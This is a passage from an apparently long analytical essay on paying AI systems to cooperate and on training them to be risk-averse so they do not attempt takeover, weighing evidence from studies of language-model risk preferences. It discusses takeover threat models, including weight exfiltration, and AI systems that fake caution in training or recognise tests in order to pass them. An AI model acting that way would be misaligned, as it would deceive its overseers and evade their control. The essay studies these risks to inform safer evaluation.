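The temperature T sets how noisy the agent's choices are. It describes those choices as a whole, unlike a language model's temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks words. When T is close to zero, the agent almost always picks the better option, and when T is very large, it picks at random. If the gap between the two utilities equals T, it picks the better option 73% of the time.

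For a CARA agent in the takeover gamble, the gap in expected utility between cooperation and rebellion is at most 0.01. Even a trillion-dollar payment has a utility of at most 1 and arrives only 51% of the time, so cooperation has an expected utility of at most 0.51, compared with 0.50 for rebellion. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent cooperates about 52% of the time at best. If the payment is only $394, the gap is less than 0.0001 and the agent cooperates almost exactly half the time.

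Forethought recommends paying tens or hundreds of times more than the minimum, partly because larger offers would better withstand departures from textbook risk aversion. For this agent, raising the payment from $394 to $1,000 provides nearly all the benefit that any larger payment could. Making the promise more reliable helps much more, as the table shows for payments large enough to have a utility of almost 1.

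| | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure $40 in the small gamble | 53% | 80% |
| Cooperates if payment is 51% likely | 52% | 73% |
| Cooperates if payment is 60% likely | 73% | 99.995% |
| Cooperates if payment is 90% likely | 98% | Practically always |
| Rebels at least once in 100 independent opportunities, payment 60% likely | Practically certain | 0.5% |
| Rebels at least once in 100 independent opportunities, payment 90% likely | 84% | Practically never |

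Forethought imagines CARA systems facing the takeover gamble at every moment and says that "they will choose the payments every time". That is true of exact maximizers, but a system that cooperates 98% of the time would probably rebel at least once in 100 opportunities, even though it looks dependable in any single test.

A temperature of 0.1 is very high. A developer would notice that the model's choices in the small gamble were close to random, and she could estimate T from them. If the model took the sure $40 in 95% of trials, T would be about 0.005, and a system with that little noise would almost never rebel by mistake when payment was 90% likely. But this estimate applies to the takeover gamble only if the noise doesn't change as the stakes rise, which she can't check with real high stakes.

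The figures for 100 opportunities also assume that the model's mistakes are independent. This is reasonable if they come from randomness in how the model picks words in unrelated conversations, but unrealistic if they come from features of the situation, because the model would then repeat the mistake whenever those features recurred. At the extreme, training might have a 98% chance of producing a model that always cooperates and a 2% chance of producing one that always rebels. The chance of at least one rebellion would then stay at 2% however many opportunities there were, but if a rebellion did happen, all the model's copies would rebel together.

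Independence is also unrealistic for the steps of a single takeover. A model that started to rebel by mistake would probably return to cooperating at the next step, so a plan with twenty steps would need a long run of mistakes. This protection fails if an early step is hard to undo, such as copying the model's weights to an outside server. The model might then expect humans to discover the copy and withhold its pay. If its estimate of p fell below q, continuing to rebel would become the better option even for an exact CARA maximizer.

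### What large incentives do for people

Random mistakes would matter less if an agent took more care when the stakes were higher. People do take more care, but it doesn't help them much. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi on four kinds of problem that people often get wrong. In one, the students estimated how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. The correct answer is about 8%, but people usually guess much higher because they neglect how rare the disease is among the women screened.

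The students could earn a maximum bonus of either $1.30, which is typical for a laboratory experiment, or $130, which was more than a month's income for most of them. The larger bonus increased the time they spent on a problem by about 40%. Yet it had no statistically detectable effect on their error rates in five of the six tasks (counting the abstract and more intuitive versions of two problems separately). Even with $130 at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Performance clearly improved only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer, and the gain was about 0.2 standard deviations. A group of 68 researchers had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by 25% on average.

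Enke and colleagues suggest that large incentives make people rely less on their first intuition, but that trying harder doesn't give them a method they don't have. A person who uses the priority heuristic might therefore use it more slowly when a fortune is at stake. The stakes can still change what people choose. Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious when the real payments were large, but that doesn't mean they calculated better.

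A language model differs in two respects. It usually knows how to calculate expected utility, so it is less likely to fail for lack of a method. But it won't necessarily think longer when the stakes are high. How long it reasons depends on its training and settings, and nothing in the administrative version of the takeover gamble would obviously prompt extra thought.

### Longer reasoning and consistency

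If a model thinks for longer, its mistakes may become less consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split models' errors into bias, the tendency to be wrong in the same way each time, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, generally with at least 30 attempts per question.

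Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and with the number of actions a model took. Hard questions take longer, which explains part of this. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer-than-usual attempts were also much more incoherent, but about as accurate. Allowing models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is confused rather than the cause of its inconsistency.

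The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Increasing network size reduced bias faster than variance. The larger networks seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

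Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so this result does not by itself show that capable systems are poor approximations of maximizers. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.20, half of it variance, and a larger model has a total error of 0.05, four-fifths of it variance. The larger model is more incoherent by this measure, but its variance is 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the small model. The noisy-choice calculation depends on the absolute amount of noise, so the larger model could be the safer one.

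Hägele and colleagues expect the failures that remain to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and their results support this prediction. However, they measured errors against known correct answers, so they could not test whether a model had a hidden goal. They also note that variance would matter less where developers had rewarded the wrong thing.

Combining several attempts reduces the inconsistency. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of attempts, the variance fell in proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. Similarly, if the agent that cooperates only 52% of the time made its decision 101 times independently and followed the majority, it would cooperate about 69% of the time, and with 1,001 votes about 94%. The voting would have to happen before the agent acted, because an agent usually can't undo its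 actions and try again. Voting also wouldn't correct a mistake that the agent made every time, such as a wrong belief about whether humans would pay.

### Reasoning often leads to average payoffs

Reasoning makes models' choices between gambles more regular, but mostly by making them risk-neutral. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models, 360 people and an idealized agent that always takes the higher average payoff. Leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like the idealized agent, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, compared with below 0.5 for leading conversational models. The reasoning models' choices also hardly changed with the order of the options or with whether the question described gains or losses.

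Comparisons between open models with different training suggest that training for mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference. For example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. The study tested many models but used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it covers few kinds of risk.

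Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes, such as fifteen payments of $100 and five of nothing. Every leading model then behaved less like the idealized agent, with a dramatic shift in the conversational models and a moderate one in the reasoning models. A real takeover opportunity would not come with stated odds either, so a model that calculates neatly when given the odds might calculate less, or differently, in that situation.

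Comparisons within a single model support the same conclusion. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models with reasoning on and off. Without reasoning, their choices often barely responded to the difference in average payoffs. With reasoning and a neutral prompt, they valued gains almost in proportion to their size, which means a nearly straight utility curve. But inducing fear through one of the study's two methods often made models extremely risk-averse, and Qwen3-8B almost never gambled in some settings. So a reasoning model's attitude to risk can still depend on the tone of the situation.

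Reasoning can also make a model more decisive without making it more rational. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters explained their thinking before they chose. Their choices generally became less random (a lower temperature in the logit rule), but the effect on risk aversion was mixed. Their tendency to favor an option for its position in the list mostly grew stronger. The estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and reversed direction for Qwen 3. The study suggests that the written reasoning may justify such a bias instead of correcting it.

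Reasoning may make models more alert to danger. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that reasoning made models 13% more responsive to signs of risk, though less responsive to social pressure in the prompt. This finding is about the values that models express, not their choices between gambles, but it suggests that reasoning might make a model more cautious about a takeover that looks dangerous.

Risk neutrality is common among the newest models but not inevitable. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* compared successive GPT models on a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and a sure 7.57 tokens. The figure rose to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the study classifies as exactly risk neutral. The tests did not use the models' extended reasoning modes, so extended reasoning cannot explain the trend.

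Claude Opus 5 stayed cautious but was also the noisiest of the four leading models in the study's stability tests. Its point of indifference varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. None of these models was both precise and moderately risk-averse, as a CARA agent is.

### Whose utility the model would calculate with

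A model that stops to calculate needs a utility function, which could be, for example, its own, its user's, or the textbook rule that each additional dollar adds the same utility.

A model that calculated with its own CARA utility curve would become safer by deliberating, because it would make fewer random mistakes. A model that used the textbook rule would choose like a risk-neutral agent, so it would turn down the sure $40 and rebel for a large enough prize. If training had made such a model habitually cautious, it would lose that caution when the stakes were high enough to make it deliberate.

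An assistant that calculates on its user's behalf would behave differently. If a wealthy user faces a $100 gamble, it should usually recommend the higher average payoff, so risk neutrality in the small gamble could be good advice. In the takeover gamble, it would count a rebellion its user didn't want as a loss, however large the prize. This assistant would be the safest of the three, but its restraint would come from serving the user's interests, not from the curvature of its utility over its own resources.

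How developers train a model to be cautious affects which calculation it makes. A model trained on Zhang and colleagues' worked answers may just apply their CARA formula more carefully when it reasons for longer. The character-trained Gemma model refused gambles without calculating, so its refusals don't indicate what it would choose after working out the odds.

The developer can test for this at small stakes by offering her model a choice between a 50% chance of $100 and various sure sums, with no reasoning, a little reasoning and a lot. If the model calculates with its own CARA curve, its switching point would stay near $38 with more reasoning, and its choices around that point would become less random. If it uses the textbook rule, the switching point would move towards $50 with more reasoning, which would suggest that the model's caution depends on limited reasoning. If it calculates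 for the user, the switching point would shift when she describes a user who is poorer or more anxious about losses.

### Would caution survive reflection?

Forethought argues that CARA preferences are stable under reflection, meaning that an agent with them would find no reason to give them up. This holds even though they can lead to choices that seem foolish, such as taking a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe. The preferences meet all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so the usual money pumps don't work against a CARA agent. The agent is also safe from Dutch books if its beliefs are consistent.

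A CARA agent is as cautious about each of many independent gambles as it is about a single one, so the argument that risks even out over many choices gives it no reason to change. The argument does apply to the logarithmic agent with no wealth. That agent would swap one round of the small gamble for about $9, but it would value a thousand independent rounds at nearly $50 each, because the total is almost certain to be close to $50,000. If it considered its choices together, it would have a reason to be less cautious in each of them.

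Suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 could make itself risk-neutral before facing the takeover gamble with a payment of $500. It would judge the change by its current preferences. By those preferences, cooperating, which it will do if it stays as it is, has an expected utility of about 0.507, compared with 0.500 for rebelling, which it will do if it becomes risk-neutral. It therefore prefers to stay as it is.

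The argument works only because the agent already cares about money in this way. A model that wants as much money as possible on average, but has picked up a habit of taking the sure option, would judge the habit by that goal when it reflects. It would find that the habit costs it an average of $10 in every small gamble and about half of W in the takeover gamble, so it would have strong reason to drop the habit. A model with only a collection of rules and no settled goal has nothing fixed to judge the rules by. The consistency of CARA would not give it a reason to choose CARA in particular, because risk neutrality meets the same four conditions and is just as unaffected by repetition, and the average payoff is easier to calculate.

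Forethought offers a conjecture in reply. It again uses the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on average and is therefore risk-neutral in dollars. To make that AI risk-averse, training has to change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. An AI that had false beliefs about money or acted against its own goal would do badly in the rest of its training. Forethought therefore thinks the goal is most likely to change, in which case the AI's caution would be a real preference and not a habit.

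This is a good reason to expect some effect on a model's goals, but it assumes that a lapse in rationality would show up in other tasks. A habit that appears only when the model chooses among lotteries would not hurt its performance elsewhere, so training on other tasks would not tend to remove it. An AI that was only pretending to be cautious would not have to change at all, because choosing the cautious option in training would serve its goal if it helped keep that goal intact. Payments for ordinary work would make the conjecture more plausible, because a conflict between the model's habit and its goal would then be harder to confine to one kind of question.

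## What a low-stakes record shows when the kind of system is unknown

A developer who can't tell whether her model's caution is a settled preference or a habit still has to decide how far to trust it. She can list the kinds of system that would have produced the model's low-stakes record, give each a weight, and work out what each would do when the stakes are enormous.

Suppose the model has left every small forbidden gain alone and has always taken the sure $40 in the small gamble. At least four kinds of system would do this:

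- A maximizer with a bounded utility function, for which an enormous prize is worth little more than a modest one.
- A maximizer with a nearly straight utility curve, which holds back only because it expects a penalty, such as retraining, for looking reckless or getting caught.
- A heuristic policy whose caution extends to large stakes, perhaps because large sums trigger a habit of asking a human.
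- A heuristic policy whose caution does not extend, because it depends on cues that appear only in small, familiar choices.

### Why a longer record may not help

Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If all four systems were certain to refuse, the rule multiplies every weight by 1, so the weights don't change, however many refusals we observe.

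This example gives each hypothesis a weight of 0.25 and sets the chances of restraint at high stakes, in the order of the list, at 0.95, 0.05, 0.9 and 0.5. The forecast is the weighted average, 0.60, regardless of the record's length. These inputs are guesses, so the table shows how much each weight matters by changing one at a time and sharing the remainder equally among the other three hypotheses.

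| Hypothesis | Chance of restraint at high stakes | Forecast if its weight is 0 | Forecast if its weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded maximizer | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Near-linear maximizer deterred by penalties | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Heuristic policy, caution extends | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Heuristic policy, caution does not extend | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The forecast depends most on the weight given to the deterred maximizer. With these inputs, proof that the model was a heuristic policy of either kind would raise the forecast to 0.70, while proof that it was a maximizer would lower it to 0.50. Evidence against the curvature argument is therefore not necessarily bad news about the model.

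The 0.5 for the last hypothesis is the least certain of the four restraint probabilities. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces the forecast to 0.50, and raising it to 0.9 increases the forecast to 0.70. Forethought lists several characters that a model might adopt if developers train it to avoid risk, including unambitious, timid and easily satisfied ones, and ones that regret lost bets. An easily satisfied model would have little reason to want the universe, but one that merely hates losing might attempt a takeover that looked safe.

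A long record does help when the hypotheses predict different things about it. Suppose the last system fails 1% of small tests and the other three never fail. The last system then has only a 0.7% chance of passing 500 in a row, so a clean record of that length nearly rules it out. But the forecast rises only to 0.63, because the tests don't rule out the deterred maximizer, which has the strongest reason to keep its record clean.

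### Five agents with the same record

The next table compares agents from the earlier sections, all of which take the sure $40. In the takeover gamble, the payment for cooperating is $394 and the prize for rebelling is $1 trillion.

| Agent | Small gamble | Takeover gamble | What would reverse the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, α = 0.01 | Sure $40 | Cooperates | A payment below about $393 |
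| Logarithmic, no wealth | Sure $40 | Rebels | A payment of about $582 billion |
| Priority heuristic | Sure $40 | Rebels | A 60% chance of payment, whatever the sum |
| Rank coding, remembered prizes up to $100 | Sure $40 | Cooperates | A payment below about $91 |
| Rank coding, remembered prizes up to $1 trillion | Sure $40 | Rebels | A payment of about $582 billion |

Knowing whether an agent is a maximizer is not enough to predict what it does in the takeover gamble, because one of the two maximizers cooperates and so does one of the three heuristic agents. The developer needs tests that distinguish the individual agents, and some of these are easy to run.

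### Changing the numbers

One test scales all the payoffs together. Adding zeros to the small gamble doesn't distinguish the five agents, because they all still take the sure sum. Halving the payoffs separates the CARA agent from the other four. Offered $20 for sure or a 50% chance of $50, it gambles, because it values the gamble at about $22, while the others take the $20. Forethought's example of a training question is a choice between $4 and a 50% chance of $10, which is the small gamble divided by ten. An agent with α = 0.01 would gamble there too, so a model that took the $4 would have learned a broader caution than the target. However, a model might also gamble out of carelessness if it treats $20 as trivial.

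A more revealing test raises only the large prize. The table shows how large that prize must be before each agent gives up a sure $40 or a sure $100 for a 50% chance of winning it.

| Agent | Gives up $40 once the prize exceeds | Gives up $100 once the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $80 | $200 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $108 | Never |
| Priority heuristic | $400 | $1,000 |
| Rank coding, up to $1 trillion | $1,600 | $10,000 |
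| Logarithmic, no wealth | $1,680 | $10,200 |
| Rank coding, up to $100 | Never | Never |

The CARA agent gives up $40 quite readily but never gives up $100 for a 50% chance of a prize, because $100 has a utility of 0.63 and a 50% chance of any prize has an expected utility of at most 0.50. Together, the two thresholds identify most of these agents using prizes of little more than $10,000. Only the logarithmic agent and the wide-range rank-based agent remain hard to tell apart. Also, no test can confirm that an agent would never give up a given sum.

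A larger prize may also make the system suspect a test. Suppose a risk-neutral system faces the takeover gamble with a prize of $100,000 and thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that the prize is real. Rebellion is then worth about $50 to it on average. If it expects the $394 on the usual terms whether or not the prize is real, cooperation is worth about $201, so it cooperates. As long as doubling the prize at least halves the chance it assigns to the prize being real, the system looks as if its utility had a ceiling, even though it would rebel for a trillion dollars that it had verified for itself.

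The developer can partly distinguish her model's beliefs from its preferences by asking about each separately. Wang and colleagues did something similar in a 30-question survey of everyday risks, using one prompt to ask how likely the model was to do an activity and another to have it rate how risky the activity was. The developer could ask her model how likely the offer is to be genuine, though the model could lie to hide its suspicion.

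A maximizer should make the same choice whether an amount is stated in dollars or cents, but a policy that responds to the number of zeros may not. In the earlier toy calculation, the model whose attraction to risk grew faster than its alarm would decline a gamble for $10,000 but accept the same gamble for 1,000,000 cents. However, the priority heuristic also passes this test, because it depends only on ratios, and a maximizer fails it if it makes a conversion error. Asking the model to convert the sums before it chooses would expose such errors.

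*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* first offered nine models gambles over abstract tokens, then told them that the tokens would determine how many GPU cores a system received, how strongly its later responses would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person got. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change in the switching point, and 18 of those changes were towards caution. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to the change at all. These shifts are not evidence of a heuristic, because a maximizer could also have good reason to respond to a change in what the tokens buy. The first few extra cores, for example, may be more useful than later ones. A fair test of how a system responds to units would change the unit while keeping the value of what's on offer fixed.

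### Changing the training and the setting

The developer could also train two copies of her model on the same choice rule, one with prizes up to $100 and the other up to $10,000, and give both the same questions. If both copies learned the intended utility curve, they should agree. If they rank amounts against those they remember, they should disagree about the takeover gamble, because $394 exceeds every amount the first copy remembers but only about two-thirds of those the second remembers. Maximizers might also disagree, because a wider range of prizes teaches them more about the curve, and a copy that saw only small prizes might have learned a slightly different α. The developer should therefore first check that the two copies switch at the same point on small gambles.

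The remaining test varies how prominently the prompt mentions the stakes. The sum could be in the first line, in an attachment, or nowhere, as in the administrative version of the takeover gamble. A maximizer that works out the consequences would choose the same way each time, but a heuristic policy might be cautious only when the sum is in plain view. The developer has to rule out that the system missed the attachment, since a maximizer that did so would also change its choice. She also has to consider again whether the system suspects a test, because a trillion dollars in the first line looks more like one than a routine permission request does.

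*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* has some evidence that cautious models behave more consistently when a scenario states a disastrous consequence. When a bad result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, these models stayed cautious, and rewording the prompt moved their switching points by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalized scale. When the bad result was only less revenue or fewer trips, rewording moved them by 0.15 to 0.24. The study's tentative explanation is that a stated disaster leaves a model with one defensible rule, while a vaguer loss makes it decide each time which rule applies. The evidence comes from a handful of scenarios, but if the explanation is right, caution would be least dependable in situations like the administrative version, where the text doesn't state the disaster.

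### A published ladder of stakes

The same study gives the most direct published measurement of how current models' caution changes with the size of the stakes. Each gamble was equally likely to pay half or one and a half times its average value, and the average rose in steps from $10 to $10 million. The researchers offered each model a choice between the gamble and each of 41 sure sums, 50 times per sum, to find the sum at which it switched from one to the other. The table shows approximately how far this switching point was below the gamble's average value.

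| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | Within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

The four frontier models became more cautious as the sums grew, even though their questions were hypothetical. Holt and Laury's participants did the same with real money. The study suggests that the models may be copying human behaviour in their training data, or that safety training makes them more careful when more is at stake, but its results don't show which explanation is right.

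None of the simple agents fits these figures. An agent using the priority heuristic would switch 35% below the average at every scale, and one with constant relative risk aversion would also switch at a fixed percentage below the average. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) that switched 15% below the average at $10 million would be almost exactly risk-neutral at $100,000, but Gemini and Opus were noticeably cautious even at $10.

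The ladder also stops short of the sums the developer needs to know about. A logarithmic agent that scores only the payoffs switches 13.4% below the gamble's average. If a maximizer that scores only the payoffs stayed clearly more cautious than this at all larger sums, its utility would have a ceiling, and if it stayed less cautious, it would not. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol is below the line and Sonnet 5 is above it, while Gemini and Opus are too close to call. All four were still changing with scale, so even Sonnet's position is weak evidence of what it would do at $1 trillion. The gambles were also mild, with even odds and no outcome worse than half the average, whereas a failed rebellion leaves a system with nothing.

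Another scenario in the study is closer to the question of power. A model chooses between making a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review and taking a gamble that sets the number at either 80 or 10. In one published answer, Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14 and explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, offered a fixed 34, calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. According to the study, the written explanations may not be the real reasons. Still, Opus's answer suggests a fifth hypothesis, that the system doesn't want the prize. Giving that hypothesis a weight of 0.2 and a 0.95 chance of restraint, and shrinking the other four weights in proportion, would raise the forecast from 0.60 to 0.67.

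### Rare failures and unfamiliar stakes

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule puts its true failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After a thousand clean tests, that limit is about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar choices.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from each test. It measures how probable the unwanted behaviour was in response to each query, even if the behaviour did not occur. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these probabilities to forecast how the risk grows when a deployed model handles far more queries than the developer tested. The forecasts assume that the test queries represent the later ones. According to the paper, past usage may make this true for many risks. It also suggests running small beta tests and updating the forecasts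 as new evidence arrives.

That assumption fails for a takeover opportunity. A million more requests about invoices might include a very strange invoice, but they wouldn't give a model its first real chance to seize the world's resources. The paper also considers searching for inputs that trigger a behaviour. Such a search can find cases too rare to matter, and it can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

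The method could still improve a ladder of stakes. Suppose the developer's model takes the safe option in every test at $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. Counting its choices would show no trend. But if she measured the probability of the risky answer, she might find that it rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand over those steps. That would warn her long before the first visible failure.

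### Training below $1,000 and testing up to $100,000

Forethought proposes this kind of test for trained caution. Developers would train a system only on gambles with prizes below $1,000, then test it with prizes up to $100,000. If the caution carried over, Thornley and MacAskill would be more confident that it also extended to a takeover attempt. They also want developers to vary the training widely but reserve some kinds of variation for the test.

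How much a pass would show depends on the questions. A logarithmic agent would pass a question offering a sure $1,000 or a 50% chance of $100,000, because it prefers the sure amount. It would fail if the sure amount were only $100, because it would then take the gamble. The priority heuristic takes the gamble in both cases, so it fails both questions. A test made up of lopsided choices like the second would therefore rule out several agents that rebel in the takeover gamble, but it would not distinguish between two agents whose utilities differ only above $10 million.

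Failing the test would not prove that the system was dangerous, either. The agent with α = 0.000001 values a 50% chance of $100,000 at nearly $49,000, so it looks almost risk-neutral throughout the test. Yet about $4 million would be enough to get it to cooperate in the takeover gamble, because its utility curve bends mostly at amounts larger than those in the test.

Dhoot and colleagues' results provide a rough check on whether one step of a ladder predicts the next. They trained twelve risk-averse versions of each of four models, using differently worded descriptions of the same character. Calculated from their published figures, the correlation between a version's cooperation rate with prizes up to $1 million and its rate at astronomical stakes was 0.98 for Gemma-4-31B, 0.85 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.59 for Gemma-4-12B and about zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Noise may explain some of the weaker correlations,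 because each rate comes from about 200 questions and the versions of some models differed little.

Even the high correlation for Gemma-4-31B held only among versions trained by the same method. One character-trained version cooperated in 59% of questions at the lower stakes and 54% at the astronomical ones. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning also cooperated in 59% at the lower stakes, but in only 33.5% at the astronomical ones. A developer who knew only the low-stakes rate could not have told which drop to expect.

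The test also covers only a 100-fold increase in stakes, from $1,000 to $100,000, while $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, is a billion times more than $100,000. A real opportunity would not come as a menu with stated odds either. Forethought acknowledges "a huge gulf" and replies that every alignment technique faces it. That is a fair defence of risk aversion against rival techniques, but it gives no more reason to expect a good result from any particular system.

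The four hypotheses give a rough estimate of how much a pass should change the forecast. Suppose the bounded maximizer and the policy whose caution extends would each pass with a probability of 0.9, and the policy whose caution does not extend with a probability of 0.6. The deterred maximizer would pass with a probability of only 0.3, because a large enough prize outweighs the penalty that deters it. A pass then raises the forecast from 0.60 to 0.73, and a fail lowers it to 0.32. But if the deterred maximizer recognizes the test and also passes with a probability of 0.9, a pass raises the forecast only to 0.61.

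A system that faked risk aversion during training would have the same reason to fake it as the stakes in the test rise. Most of the test's value therefore depends on whether a system that wants the money would believe it could safely take it. The developer could learn more from a convincing opportunity to take $10,000 unobserved than from a list of options that includes $10 million.
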